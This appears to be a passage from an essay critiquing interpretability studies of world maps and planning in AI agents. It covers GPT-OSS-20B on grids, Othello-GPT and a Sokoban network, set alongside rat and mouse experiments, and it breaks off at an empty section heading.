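Arghal and colleagues combined several of these methods in a study of one agent. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025, move through grids to a goal square. They altered the grids in ways that should not matter to an agent heading for the goal, decoded a map and a route from the model's activations, compared its moves with the decoded map, and tried to change its moves by patching. They conclude that the agent's moves broadly fit its internal picture of the grid, and that many of its mistakes come from errors in that picture rather than from the lack of a goal. However, several of their measures have a weak baseline or none. The baselines below are additions to their analysis and considerably weaken the second conclusion.

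### The task

The researchers made ten grids for each combination of five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and six wall densities, from empty rooms to mazes without loops. They ran the agent ten times on each grid. Before every move, the model received the whole grid as text, one token per square, with "A" for its own position, "G" for the goal and "#" for walls. It wrote out its reasoning and then chose up, down, left or right. A run ended when the agent reached the goal or had made 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest path needed.

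Arghal and colleagues first tried hiding the squares the agent had not yet seen. GPT-OSS-20B then backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made all of these mistakes except walking into walls. Such failures would have made it hard to tell a lack of skill from the lack of a goal, so the researchers kept the grid fully visible. But this makes the study less informative about maps. Unlike Tolman's rats, which had to remember the maze, this agent can read the layout from its prompt before each move, so it doesn't need a stored map.

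### How well it moved

The main behavioural measure is the share of moves that lie on a shortest path to the goal. This share fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and it also fell as the researchers added walls. In empty rooms every move was optimal. Distance from the goal affected the share mainly on the larger grids. An agent with limited skill would show this pattern if it were heading for the goal. The figures probably understate what the model can do, because the researchers set its reasoning effort to "low". At higher settings the model did not finish reasoning about large, dense grids even with 10,000 tokens.

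The researchers also rotated the grids by 90 degrees, reflected them, transposed them (exchanging rows and columns) and swapped the start and goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on any measure. They infer that the agent responds to the structure of the task and not to incidental features of a grid.

But the test could miss some incidental habits, such as a preference for moving right. If the original grids have goals in all directions, rotation would help an agent with this habit on some grids and hurt it on others, and a test for an overall difference might find nothing. Comparing the size of the change on each grid with the ordinary variation between runs would be more sensitive. An agent with no such bias might still not be searching, because a rule that depends only on where the goal is relative to the agent works equally well on a rotated grid.

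### Keys, useful and useless

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and about 99% of its moves were optimal at each stage. Arghal and colleagues take this to show that the agent successfully handled an instrumental goal, meaning one that matters only as a step towards another. However, the prompt told the agent that if a door blocked the path, it should go to the key, then the door, then the goal, so the agent did not have to discover this sequence itself.

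The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, so non-optimal moves towards the key made up roughly 2% of the total. On open ground, two of the four possible moves usually bring an agent closer to a key in another row and column, so the share expected by chance is probably nearer to 50% than to zero.

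In a third type of grid, two paths to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The published table doesn't report how often the agent took the same path when the key was absent, so this figure doesn't show how much the key attracted it. The agent reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. The researchers say the bias toward the key lowered success, but with about 100 runs of each kind, a gap of four points could easily be due to chance.

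Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The agent's attraction to keys could also come from the prompt, which explains what keys do and says that the agent must pick one up before it can open a door. In either case, the attraction could be a weak goal of collecting keys or a habit triggered by seeing one. The experiment can't distinguish between these because it didn't vary how much the key or the goal square was worth to the agent.

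### The decoded map

To decode the map, the researchers recorded activations at the last three tokens before the model began to reason and the three tokens after it finished. These tokens are formatting markers, not part of the grid. The researchers trained a probe to use the activations and the coordinates of one square to classify that square as agent, goal, wall or empty. Applying the probe to every square produced a map. The main results use activations from layer 15, in the middle of the network, recorded before reasoning. Arghal and colleagues give the accuracies for each grid size on a conference poster.

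| Grid | Nonlinear probe, squares correct | Linear probe, squares correct | Agent placed exactly | Goal placed exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 72.4% | 20.3% | 83% | 80% |
| 9 by 9 | 69.4% | 28.7% | 45% | 52% |
| 11 by 11 | 74.7% | 31.6% | 42% | 37% |
| 13 by 13 | 70.7% | 27.6% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 by 15 | 69.0% | 39.1% | 40% | 20% |

The last two columns are the most informative. On the largest grids, the probe identified the agent's exact square 40% of the time, while a random choice among the 169 inner squares would succeed less than 1% of the time. The probe's average error was less than two squares at every grid size. This is good evidence that the approximate positions of the agent and the goal are available at the end of the prompt. The prompt contains both positions, so the model didn't have to infer them, but it did carry them forward to tokens that don't describe the grid.

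The overall accuracy of about 70% is less impressive than it looks, because much of a small grid can be guessed from its size alone. In a 7 by 7 grid, the outer wall takes up 24 of the 49 squares. The probe's published error rates imply that the average grid of this size had about 29 walls and 18 open squares. Labelling the outer ring as wall and everything inside it as open would therefore get about 42 squares right, or roughly 85%, compared with the probe's 72.4%.

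The probe found 83% of the walls in these small grids, or about 24, which is the number in the outer ring. The published figures are therefore consistent with a probe that detects no inner walls, though it probably detects some on larger grids. An agent needs to know where the inner walls are to plan a detour. A map that shows only the agent and the goal gives it little more than a direction to walk in.

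Arghal and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two probes that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. But this linear probe would have failed however the model encoded the grid. It computes a score for each label by adding a contribution from the activations to a contribution from the coordinates:

score(label) = u · h + v₁x + v₂y + b

Here h is the activations, x and y are the coordinates of the square, and the probe learns weights u, v₁ and v₂ and a constant b for each label. Within one grid, h is the same for every square, so the difference between the scores for "wall" and "open" varies linearly with x and y. The probe can therefore divide walls from open squares only along a straight line, and no straight line separates the outer wall from the space it encloses. A fairer test would train a separate linear probe for each square, using the activations alone.

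The probe's training may also explain why the decoded positions look blurred. On the largest grids, the probe found the agent's true square 72% of the time, but it labelled about six squares per grid as the agent, and only 12% of those labels were correct. It labelled about twelve squares per grid as the goal. The researchers interpret the blur as the agent's own uncertainty, but they had copied the training examples of rare labels until these were as numerous as the most common one. A probe trained on such data learns that any square is as likely to hold the agent as to be open, so it labels squares as the agent on slight evidence. At least part of the blur depends on the probe, because when the researchers trained a separate probe for each grid size, fewer of the agent and goal labels were false, though on the larger grids these probes also missed more of the true squares.

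The map became harder to decode after the model had reasoned. On 11 by 11 grids, overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and the probe found only 55% of true agent squares, down from 85%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning reorganises the model's representations so that they encode less about the surroundings and more about the next move. A less dramatic explanation is that the model had already chosen a move in its written reasoning, so the last few tokens only had to carry that move forward. The grid was still in the prompt, and the model could have used it again.

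### Moves judged by the decoded map

An agent with a mistaken map may make a move that looks foolish but is sensible given that map. To look for such cases, Arghal and colleagues took the map decoded before each move, put the agent and the goal on their most likely squares, and worked out the best moves on that map. The agent chose one of those moves 82.5% of the time, averaged over the five grid sizes. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. In their lay summary, they say that in many cases an apparently poor choice fits a mistaken internal picture of the world.

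The true grid predicts the agent's moves better than the decoded map does at every grid size, and in all but one row of a table that also breaks the results down by wall density. An appendix gives the reverse rate, which is the share of moves wrong on the decoded map that were right on the true grid. It was 86.6% on the smallest grids and 61.1% on the largest. The published rates can be combined to estimate how many moves in every 1,000 were right on only one of the two.

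| Grid | Right on the true grid | Right on the decoded map | Right only on the true grid | Right only on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 973 | 901 | 85 | 13 |
| 9 by 9 | 952 | 882 | 90 | 20 |
| 11 by 11 | 841 | 773 | 186 | 118 |
| 13 by 13 | 794 | 785 | 142 | 133 |
| 15 by 15 | 787 | 785 | 130 | 128 |

(The original table has a further column, described as the share of moves that were right on both. In several rows it is larger than the share that were right on the decoded map, which is impossible, so it must measure something else.)

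If the agent followed the decoded map, the values in the last column should be higher than those in the column before it, but they aren't at any grid size. On small grids, the decoded map accounts for 13 moves that the true grid doesn't, but fails to account for 85 that the true grid does. In empty rooms, the clearest case, every move was right on the true grid, but 5.4% were wrong on the decoded map. Those errors presumably came from the probe, because an agent that represented the goal in the wrong place would sometimes have moved the wrong way.

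To explain the lower accuracy on the decoded map, Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing the likeliest square discards the agent's uncertainty, and that the agent may be planning for several plausible positions at once. They therefore allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions for the agent and the goal, and the decoded maps then matched more of the agent's moves than the true grid did. But adding candidates can only raise this figure, because each one can make more moves count as optimal. Suppose the goal is several squares to the right of the agent on open ground. If one candidate puts the goal a row higher and another puts it a row lower, then up, right and down all count as optimal, and an agent that moved at random would make an optimal move 75% of the time. A fair comparison would give the true grid the same number of nearby alternative positions.

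The 57.9% also needs a baseline, because some wrong moves would look optimal even on a map with random errors. Suppose the goal is two squares to the right of the agent on open ground, so the only optimal move is right. If the map misplaces both the agent and the goal by one square, each in a random direction, there are 16 combinations. Up is optimal on 5 of them, so a wrong move up would look optimal 31% of the time. The correct move, right, remains optimal on 15 of the 16.

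With these odds, a map with random errors could even match the agent's moves better than the true grid does, despite containing no information about what the agent believed. On the largest grids, the agent made 213 wrong moves in every 1,000. If the odds in the example applied to all its moves, about 67 of the wrong moves would count as right on the shifted map, and about 49 of the 787 right moves would count as wrong. The shifted map would then match about 805 moves, compared with 787 for the true grid. The more mistakes an agent makes, the more of them can count as right on a random map, which could be why the decoded map does relatively better on large grids.

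Real grids have walls, and the probe's errors may be larger or smaller than one square, so 31% is only an illustration. The true baseline might be well below 57.9%, and the result would then be evidence that the agent's mistakes follow from its map. One could estimate the baseline by taking the probe's errors from other grids, applying them at random and recomputing the rate. Arghal and colleagues have released the trajectories, activations and trained probes, so anyone can run this test.

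Comparing an agent's moves with its decoded beliefs is still a sensible way to check whether it fails because its map is wrong. But so far the comparison hasn't shown that a wrong map caused GPT-OSS-20B's mistakes.

### The decoded route

The researchers also tried to decode the agent's next ten moves. They trained a small transformer on 3,000 runs to predict all ten at once from the activations. They avoided predicting the moves one at a time because the decoder could then have used its earlier answers to work out later ones, and so done some of the planning itself. The best decoder got the next move right 66.5% of the time using activations from after the agent's reasoning, compared with 41.5% using activations from before it. But for stretches of five or more moves, the activations from before reasoning gave better results, with all five moves correct in 7.3% of cases.

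Arghal and colleagues compare these figures with a decoder that picks one of the four directions at random for each move. It gets N moves right with probability 0.25 to the power N, or 0.1% for five moves. The 7.3% is far higher, but a decoder could also beat chance without detecting a plan, by knowing only roughly where the goal is. If the path goes up and right equally often, such a decoder can guess between those two directions at each step. It gets the first move right 50% of the time and the first five 3.1% of the time.

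Before reasoning, the real decoder does worse than this on the first move and better on all five together. Its accuracy falls from 41.5% for the first move to 7.3% for all five, which means it gets each of the next four moves right about 65% of the time when it has got all the earlier ones right. Paths through corridors often continue in the same direction for several squares, so predicting that each move repeats the last one might do about as well. The released trajectories could be used to test this.

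The 66.5% after reasoning is weak evidence of planning for a different reason. Arghal and colleagues note that the model has usually settled on its choice by this point, which is why they don't use the probability it assigns to its answer as a measure of uncertainty. The decoder is therefore recovering a decision the model has already made, and the remaining errors are more likely to reflect the decoder's limits than uncertainty in the model's choice.

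To check whether the decoder was solving the grids itself, the researchers varied its size. A decoder with four layers was no better overall than one with two, and they argue that the larger one should have done better if it had been solving the grids. This is somewhat reassuring, but with only 3,000 training runs, the larger decoder may have had too little data to improve. They also found that the decoder's predicted path length was typically off by one move. The average path was only 4.93 moves long, so a decoder that always predicted five moves would be a useful comparison.

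Even a decoder that predicted all ten moves perfectly would not show whether the agent had planned them, as with controller A's fixed route. The agent sees the updated grid before every move, so it can choose its fifth move without having thought about it when choosing its first.

### Patching the agent

Finally, Arghal and colleagues ran a preliminary patching experiment on 7 by 7 grids. They made pairs of grids that differed in the position of either the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both. They kept only the pairs where the agent chose well in each grid, then copied activations from one grid's run into the other's. They tried this at all the grid tokens, at only the grid tokens that differed, and at the markers before and after reasoning where they had trained their probes.

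Patching a single layer (7, 15 or 23) never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, but patching all layers at once did. According to the appendix, this always worked, but according to the main text, it worked only at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer. In a control where both grids called for the same move, the move stayed the same in all 144 runs, so the patching had not simply disrupted the model.

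The successful patches are weak evidence of a map, because neither isolates a representation of the surroundings from everything else the model computes. The model gets information about the grid only from the grid's tokens, so replacing their activations in every layer is almost the same as giving it the other grid as input. Replacing the activations in every layer just before the answer probably copies over the finished decision.

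The failed patches are more informative but not conclusive. They included the layer and tokens from which the researchers had decoded the map. If the agent had relied on that copy alone, inserting a map with the goal elsewhere should have changed some of its moves. But the agent may use other copies or go back to the prompt. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* that a coding model goes back to the prompt for its current sub-goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information is spread across layers, and they describe the causal link between the decoded map and the agent's behaviour as an open challenge. In other networks, researchers have changed behaviour by editing a map directly.

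## Intervening on maps

The failed patches in GPT-OSS-20B left open whether the agent uses the map that Arghal and colleagues decoded. Researchers can show that an agent uses its map if they change only the map and the agent then behaves as the altered map predicts. A change in behaviour isn't enough by itself, because an agent that starts walking into walls after an edit may be broken. But an agent that walks to the square where the edited map puts the goal is probably getting that square from the map.

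How much an edit to the map reveals about planning depends on what the researchers change. On the nine squares, overwriting the record of the current square changes the next move even of controller A, which runs on habit. Suppose the researchers instead delete the connection from (3,2) up to the goal at (3,3) in the table that controller C searches. C normally goes right, right, up, up. Without the connection it goes right, up, up, right, so it turns at (2,1), two squares before the deleted connection. A stores no connections, so the closest equivalent is to change its row for (3,2), which affects A's move only at that square. If editing a distant connection immediately changes an agent's choice, that is evidence of search.

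### Silencing the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus

Experimenters in the 1990s could temporarily switch off a region of a rat's brain, though they couldn't edit the rat's map. Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression of Place*, did this in the plus maze. They trained rats for 14 days, four trials a day, always with the same starting box and with food in the same arm. On days 8 and 16, each rat ran one test from the opposite box, so that going to the food's usual place and making the usual turn led to different arms. Three minutes before each test, the experimenters injected saline or a 2% solution of lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, into the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus on both sides of the brain.

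| Injection | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Saline | Went to the place | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Went to the place | Went to the place |

By day 16 the saline rats were repeating the turn, but rats with the same training went to the place when the caudate nucleus was silenced. Habit had not replaced their knowledge of the place, which could still guide them when the habit was blocked. An observer who saw only the saline rats could have missed this. On day 8, silencing the hippocampus left the rats without a preference, so the habit was apparently not yet strong enough to guide their choice.

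A researcher who decoded a saline rat's position from its hippocampus on day 16 would therefore have been wrong to infer that the hippocampus was guiding the rat. However, rats don't shift from the place strategy to the turn strategy as regularly as the table suggests. *Knockdown of zif268 in the Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum Does Not Enduringly Disrupt* reports that 12 rats in a similar maze used the two strategies equally often on both days.

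Silencing a region removes everything it does, so the experiment doesn't show what kind of map the rats lost. Geerts, Chersi and colleagues (2020), in *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, reproduced the main pattern without any search. In their model, the hippocampus holds a successor representation, the stored table of expected visits, and the dorsolateral striatum (the region that Packard and McGaugh call the caudate) learns model-free values. A third component gives more weight to whichever system has made smaller prediction errors lately. The hippocampal system starts out more reliable because the simulated rats have explored the maze before finding food. As the striatal system's errors shrink, the model switches to it, since it is cheaper to run. (Geerts and colleagues describe the rats with a silent hippocampus as using the turn on day 8,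 which is stronger than the "no preference" in the original.)

Geerts and colleagues also simulate an experiment in which the map misled rats. The rats swam to a hidden platform at a fixed offset from a landmark, and the experimenters moved both every four trials. On the first trial after a move, rats with hippocampal damage found the platform faster than intact rats, which lingered where it used to be. This is more specific evidence than a loss of ability would be, because the intact rats searched where an out-of-date map would place the platform.

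### Activating place cells

In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) changed the content of the position signal. Head-fixed mice ran on a wheel to move along a two-metre virtual track. To earn sugar water, a mouse had to wait three seconds and lick at least three times in a reward zone that began 160 cm along the track. More than ten licks outside the zone ended the trial.

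In each session, the researchers first recorded about 600 neurons in the hippocampus and identified the place cells. They chose one group of cells and activated it with light for about a second whenever the mouse passed the 105 cm mark. When they activated cells that normally fire in the reward zone, the mice licked more at the 105 cm mark, well short of the zone. When they activated cells that normally fire near the start, the mice more often ran past the reward zone. Activating neurons that weren't place cells had no detectable effect on licking, although more neurons responded.

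These effects came from few cells. On average, only about 15 of the reward-zone cells responded to the light, and they responded less strongly than when a mouse runs through their place fields. Some hippocampal neurons mark the reward rather than a location, so activating them might make a mouse expect sugar without changing its sense of where it is, but Robinson and colleagues estimate that their reward-zone group included only one or two such neurons. The evidence from overshooting doesn't depend on this estimate. The researchers suggest that some mice were tracking how far they had run, and that the light set this distance back to an earlier point.

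This is good evidence that mice use the position signal. It provides little evidence of planning, because the mouse has no route to choose on a track without branches. A habit of licking at a certain place would produce the same result.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins et al., 2022) reports the corresponding experiment on a transformer. The small network, Othello-GPT, was trained on 20 million games of Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line and flip it. The network received only lists of moves, with one arbitrary token per square, and learned to predict the next move. Its first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It had not memorised the games, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible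 opening moves was almost as accurate when the test included such games.

A nonlinear probe recovered the state of each square with an error of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. To find out whether the network used this board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues picked a square and changed the activations x in small steps until the probe reported a different disc there:

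x ← x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here L measures the mismatch between the probe's output and the desired board, and α sets the step size. They repeated the edit at successive layers because later layers otherwise used unedited information and partly undid the change.

If the edited board had N legal moves, they then took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It also worked on boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have been trained on a game that led to such a board, so memorized games are a poor explanation for its predictions.

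Linear probes had done badly, with errors above 20%, but this was because of the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and a linear probe can't compute a combination of that kind. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was up to 99.6% accurate. The edit also became much simpler:

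x ← x + αw

where w is the probe's direction for the desired label. Adding this vector at each layer reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one.

However, the network can also find legal moves without decoding the whole board first. From about the middle of the game, it often has all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes decodable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use shortcuts late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Edits to the board still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that these models also learn the layout of the board.

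Othello-GPT uses its map to predict legal moves, not to win. Its training games consisted of random legal moves, and training rewarded it for predicting possible next moves, regardless of their quality. Li, Hopkins and colleagues also trained a version on games between expert players. They edited one square of its map at a time and found that many more squares affected its top prediction than the rules require. This could come from predicting where strong players will move, so it doesn't show that the model has the goal of winning.

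The board is also more like a record of the current position than a cognitive map, because it shows where the discs are but not what each move leads to. These edits are therefore like overwriting the current square on the small grid.

### Recombining what a language model has read

An experiment on ordinary language models came closer to editing connections. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 open models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters short statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." They asked about a relationship that the statements only imply, such as who Carol's grandmother is. The 14 kinds of problem included family trees, age comparisons and networks of biological interactions. The larger models answered most of them reliably, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. The researchers measured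 the first token of the answer, so the models could not reason in writing first.

A transformer computes separate activations for each token at each layer. When the model reaches the question, it can get information about the family only from the activations of the statements. Qin and colleagues recorded these activations for several prompts, combined parts of them into a "mosaic", and had the model answer from the mosaic. Because a mosaic mixes parts of conflicting prompts, it can be more informative than the patches that replaced GPT-OSS-20B's whole grid.

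In the first experiment, a second prompt said that Daisy has a daughter Eve, who has a daughter Fiona. The researchers replaced the activations for the first "Beth" with those for the first "Eve". The models then treated Eve as if she had Beth's position in the family, with Alice as her mother and Carol as her daughter. If the models stored the relationship as a label attached to the name, the replacement would have copied the label "has mother Daisy" along with Eve's name. The models must therefore store the position separately from the name.

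The two parts simply add up:

activations(name, role) ≈ name part + role part

To test this, the researchers recorded the models' activations for one name in the first role and again in the last, then subtracted one set from the other. The part representing the name cancels, leaving the difference between the roles. They added this difference to Alice's activations and subtracted it from Carol's. In most kinds of problem, the models then answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped places.

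### Links or coordinates

A model could store each stated family relationship as a separate link and combine the links when someone asks a question. Or it could combine the relationships while reading and give each person a location in a single coordinate system. Suppose the coordinate is the generation, with Alice at 0 and each daughter one step lower. Carol is then at −2, and the model can identify her as Alice's granddaughter without going through Beth.

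Both methods give the same answers to ordinary prompts. Qin and colleagues separated them as follows:

1. The model reads the control prompt, "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol."
2. It reads a donor prompt that differs only in the first relationship, "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." Here Beth is at +1 and Carol is back at 0, which makes her Alice's sister.
3. The researchers keep the control activations up to the second "Beth", and replace those for "has daughter Carol" with the donor's.
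4. They ask how Alice and Carol are related.

If the model stores links, the inserted activations contain only the link from Beth to Carol, which is the same in both prompts. The model combines it with the first link in the control prompt and answers that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. If the model stores coordinates, the inserted activations put Carol at 0, and the model should answer as if Carol were Alice's sister.

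The answers generally matched the granddaughter. In some conditions, mostly with family trees, they shifted towards the donor's answer and occasionally came close to it, so the models also do some of the combining while they read. Qin and colleagues don't know why this happens only for some questions.

Storing links and combining them on demand resembles how controller C uses its table of moves, whereas a successor representation combines them in advance. Qin and colleagues themselves compare this on-demand combining to model-based planning. The experiment also has the feature that separated C from A on the small grid. The activations for Carol are the same in the mosaic as in the donor prompt, but the first link differs, and the model's answer about Carol changes with it.

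The resemblance has limits. Each problem contains three people in a single chain, so the model never has to compare two branches. The replica Hull built out of habits could follow a chain too. The researchers also inferred from the answers that the model goes from link to link; they did not observe the intermediate steps.

A model that searched a large network of links would not be pursuing a goal just by searching, because no outcome in the family tree has any value to it. In this respect, it would be like the program that answers questions from C's table of moves. The experiment didn't vary the value of a correct answer, so its results fit a trained habit of answering questions as well as they fit a goal of answering correctly.

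### False memories in one direction

If names and roles are separate, a model answering "Who is Beth's mother?" has to find Beth's role from her name, move to the mother's role, and find the name that goes with it. A transformer looks things up with pairs of keys and values. The key determines when the model retrieves a pair, and the value is the information it gets. Qin and colleagues predicted that one set of pairs leads from names to roles and another from roles back to names.

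They first tested the order of the lookups. Averaging keys or values over many prompts with different names removes the information about any particular name. The models could still answer when this information remained only in the keys of the earlier layers and the values of the later ones. They couldn't answer with the reverse arrangement, as one would expect if the models look up the role first and the name last.

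The researchers then narrowed the name information to a few pairs and edited the ones that lead from Alice's role to her name, substituting values from the prompt about Daisy. The models still answered Beth when asked for Alice's daughter, but answered Daisy when asked for Beth's mother. No family tree fits both answers, but the proposed two-way lookup predicts exactly this mistake. The mistake would be hard to explain if the edit had merely disrupted the models.

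### Edits outside the normal range

An edit can also produce the predicted behaviour for the wrong reason. Suppose a network has a connection that makes the agent turn left when a certain pattern of activations appears, but the pattern never appears in normal use. If an edit to the map happens to create that pattern, the agent turns left as predicted, even though it doesn't normally use the map to decide where to turn. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues showing that patches can succeed through such a dormant pathway, though Wu and colleagues dispute how common this is in practice.

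*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that a wide range of intervention methods often produce activations unlike any that the network produces naturally. Some patching experiments multiply the strength of a feature by as much as 15. Such activations can be harmless or misleading, depending on how the rest of the network responds to them.

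This problem could affect some of the experiments above more than others. In the mouse experiment, the light produced weaker activity than the cells' natural response, but reward-zone cells don't normally fire in the middle of the track. The original Othello edit could use any activations that satisfied the probe. The simpler edit can only move the activations along one direction per square, so it is less likely to have accidental effects, and it worked about as well. The mosaics use activations from real prompts, but no prompt would produce the combination that makes Daisy the mother of Alice's daughter. For these models, the best reassurance is that several different edits gave the results that one account predicted, in most of the models and problems where the models could do the task.

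### Used by a habit or for a goal

If an edit works through the network's usual route, the agent uses the map, but it may use it only to trigger a habit. Researchers could check this by combining the edit with devaluation. In the mouse experiment, they could let the mouse drink sugar water until it no longer wanted any, then activate the reward-zone cells at the 105 cm mark. If the mouse licked as much as before, the position signal would be triggering a habit. If it licked less than a mouse that had filled up on something else, its response to the signal would depend on how much it wanted the sugar water. Robinson and colleagues didn't run this test.

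The same combination would work for an agent in a grid. Researchers would edit a distant connection to see whether the agent changes its route at once, and separately make the outcome worthless to see whether the agent stops going there. An agent that changed its route but kept going to the worthless outcome would be searching its map for a way to something it no longer had any reason to pursue.

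## Intervening on plans

Researchers can also try to change an agent's plan, meaning the actions it has worked out but not yet taken. Suppose controller C on the nine squares writes its path (right, right, up, up) to a list and reads its moves from there. If researchers change the list to (up, up, right, right), C goes up first, so the list controls its moves. But a controller that got its list from a programmer would respond the same way. To show that an agent plans, researchers must also show that it makes the list itself, by working out where its actions lead.

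### Interrupting replay in rats

Experimenters can't yet rewrite the path that a rat's hippocampus replays, but they can cut the replay short. Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012), in *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, did this while rats learned a W-shaped track. The rats earned rewards by visiting the arms in the order centre, left, centre, right, and so on. From an outer arm, the next correct arm was always the centre. From the centre, it was the opposite outer arm to the one they had come from, so they had to remember which one that was.

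A computer monitored the hippocampus for sharp-wave ripples, the bursts in which replay tends to occur. When it detected one, it triggered an electrical pulse that ended the ripple within 25 milliseconds of its onset and quieted the neurons for about 100 milliseconds. Four control rats received the same pulse 150 to 200 milliseconds later, and four others had no implants.

Over eight days, the six rats with interrupted ripples made more errors than the controls when leaving the centre. All six learned this part of the task more slowly than any control rat. But they returned to the centre as reliably as the controls, and their place cells kept firing in the same places. An observer could probably have decoded position equally well from either group, even though the rats with interrupted ripples were much worse at choosing an arm.

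This is good evidence that something in the ripples helps rats choose, but it needn't be a plan. A rat that remembers its last visit can follow the rule "left last time, so go right" without tracing either path in advance. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that replay supplies information about both past locations and future options. Their pulse interrupted ripples regardless of which path the cells were replaying, so the experiment can't show whether the rats needed information about the past, the future or both.

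Ripples aren't necessary for every kind of spatial memory. *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* (Deceuninck and Kloosterman, 2024) reports that disrupting ripples had no effect in tasks where rats repeatedly had to learn new locations. Some replay may also survive the disruption, since *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* (Widloski and Foster, 2025) reports that replay can occur without ripples.

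Silencing the hippocampus altogether avoids this problem. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* describes 28 rats that had to return from random places to a fixed home. Pfeiffer and Foster had seen replay of the coming route in this kind of task. The rats still took quick new paths home while the drug muscimol silenced their hippocampus, so they didn't need hippocampal replay for these trips. They may have planned with another part of the brain, or simply headed in the direction of home.

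A sense of direction doesn't help in the two-step task, where the subject has to combine the last reward with the probability that each option leads back to it. In an experiment published in 2017, muscimol in the dorsal hippocampus made rats' choices in a version of this task less model-based. This is more direct evidence that the hippocampus contributes to planning, but Akam and colleagues' latent-state learner can produce model-based choices without looking ahead, so the drug might instead have impaired the rats' ability to keep track of which outcome was currently good.

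Muscimol also lasts through many trials, so it can affect how a rat learns from each outcome as well as how it makes the next choice. Miller et al., in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, separated these effects in the orbitofrontal cortex. They found that value signals there fed a learning process elsewhere, which then updated whatever made the choices, rather than driving choices directly. Silencing the hippocampus could likewise change a rat's choices by disrupting its learning.

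### A network that learned to plan without a planner

In the puzzle Sokoban, a player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so it helps to look ahead.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such tasks called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network updates all three layers three times, and it carries the numbers over to the next move. It learns to get rewards through model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. Even so, it does better at Sokoban than MuZero, a system with a built-in planner, and it solves more puzzles if it has to wait before its first move.

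Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside this network. They trained linear probes to predict two things about each square from the network's numbers for that square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever will
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever will

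The probes did far better than similar probes given only that square's contents. A single square's contents are a poor guide to whether a box will cross it later, so the network must have combined information from elsewhere on the board. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions for all the squares as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

Bush and colleagues could also watch these routes form. In some examples, the network extended a route forward from a box, and in others backward from a target. They compare this to bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem until the paths meet. The network sometimes worked on several routes at once. In one case, it first formed a direct route that could not work, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which box would go to which target. It also adapted its routes when walls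 appeared or disappeared. Controller A could not do any of this, because it stores only one action for each square.

These selected examples show what the network can do, but not how often it does it. For a broader measure, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps in 1,000 puzzles, which gave the network 15 extra updates. Over those updates, the decoded routes matched the agent's later moves more and more closely. This shows that the plan settles on a route, but not necessarily that the route gets better. The network also solves more puzzles after extra time, however, so at least some of the changes are probably improvements.

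### Redirecting the Sokoban agent

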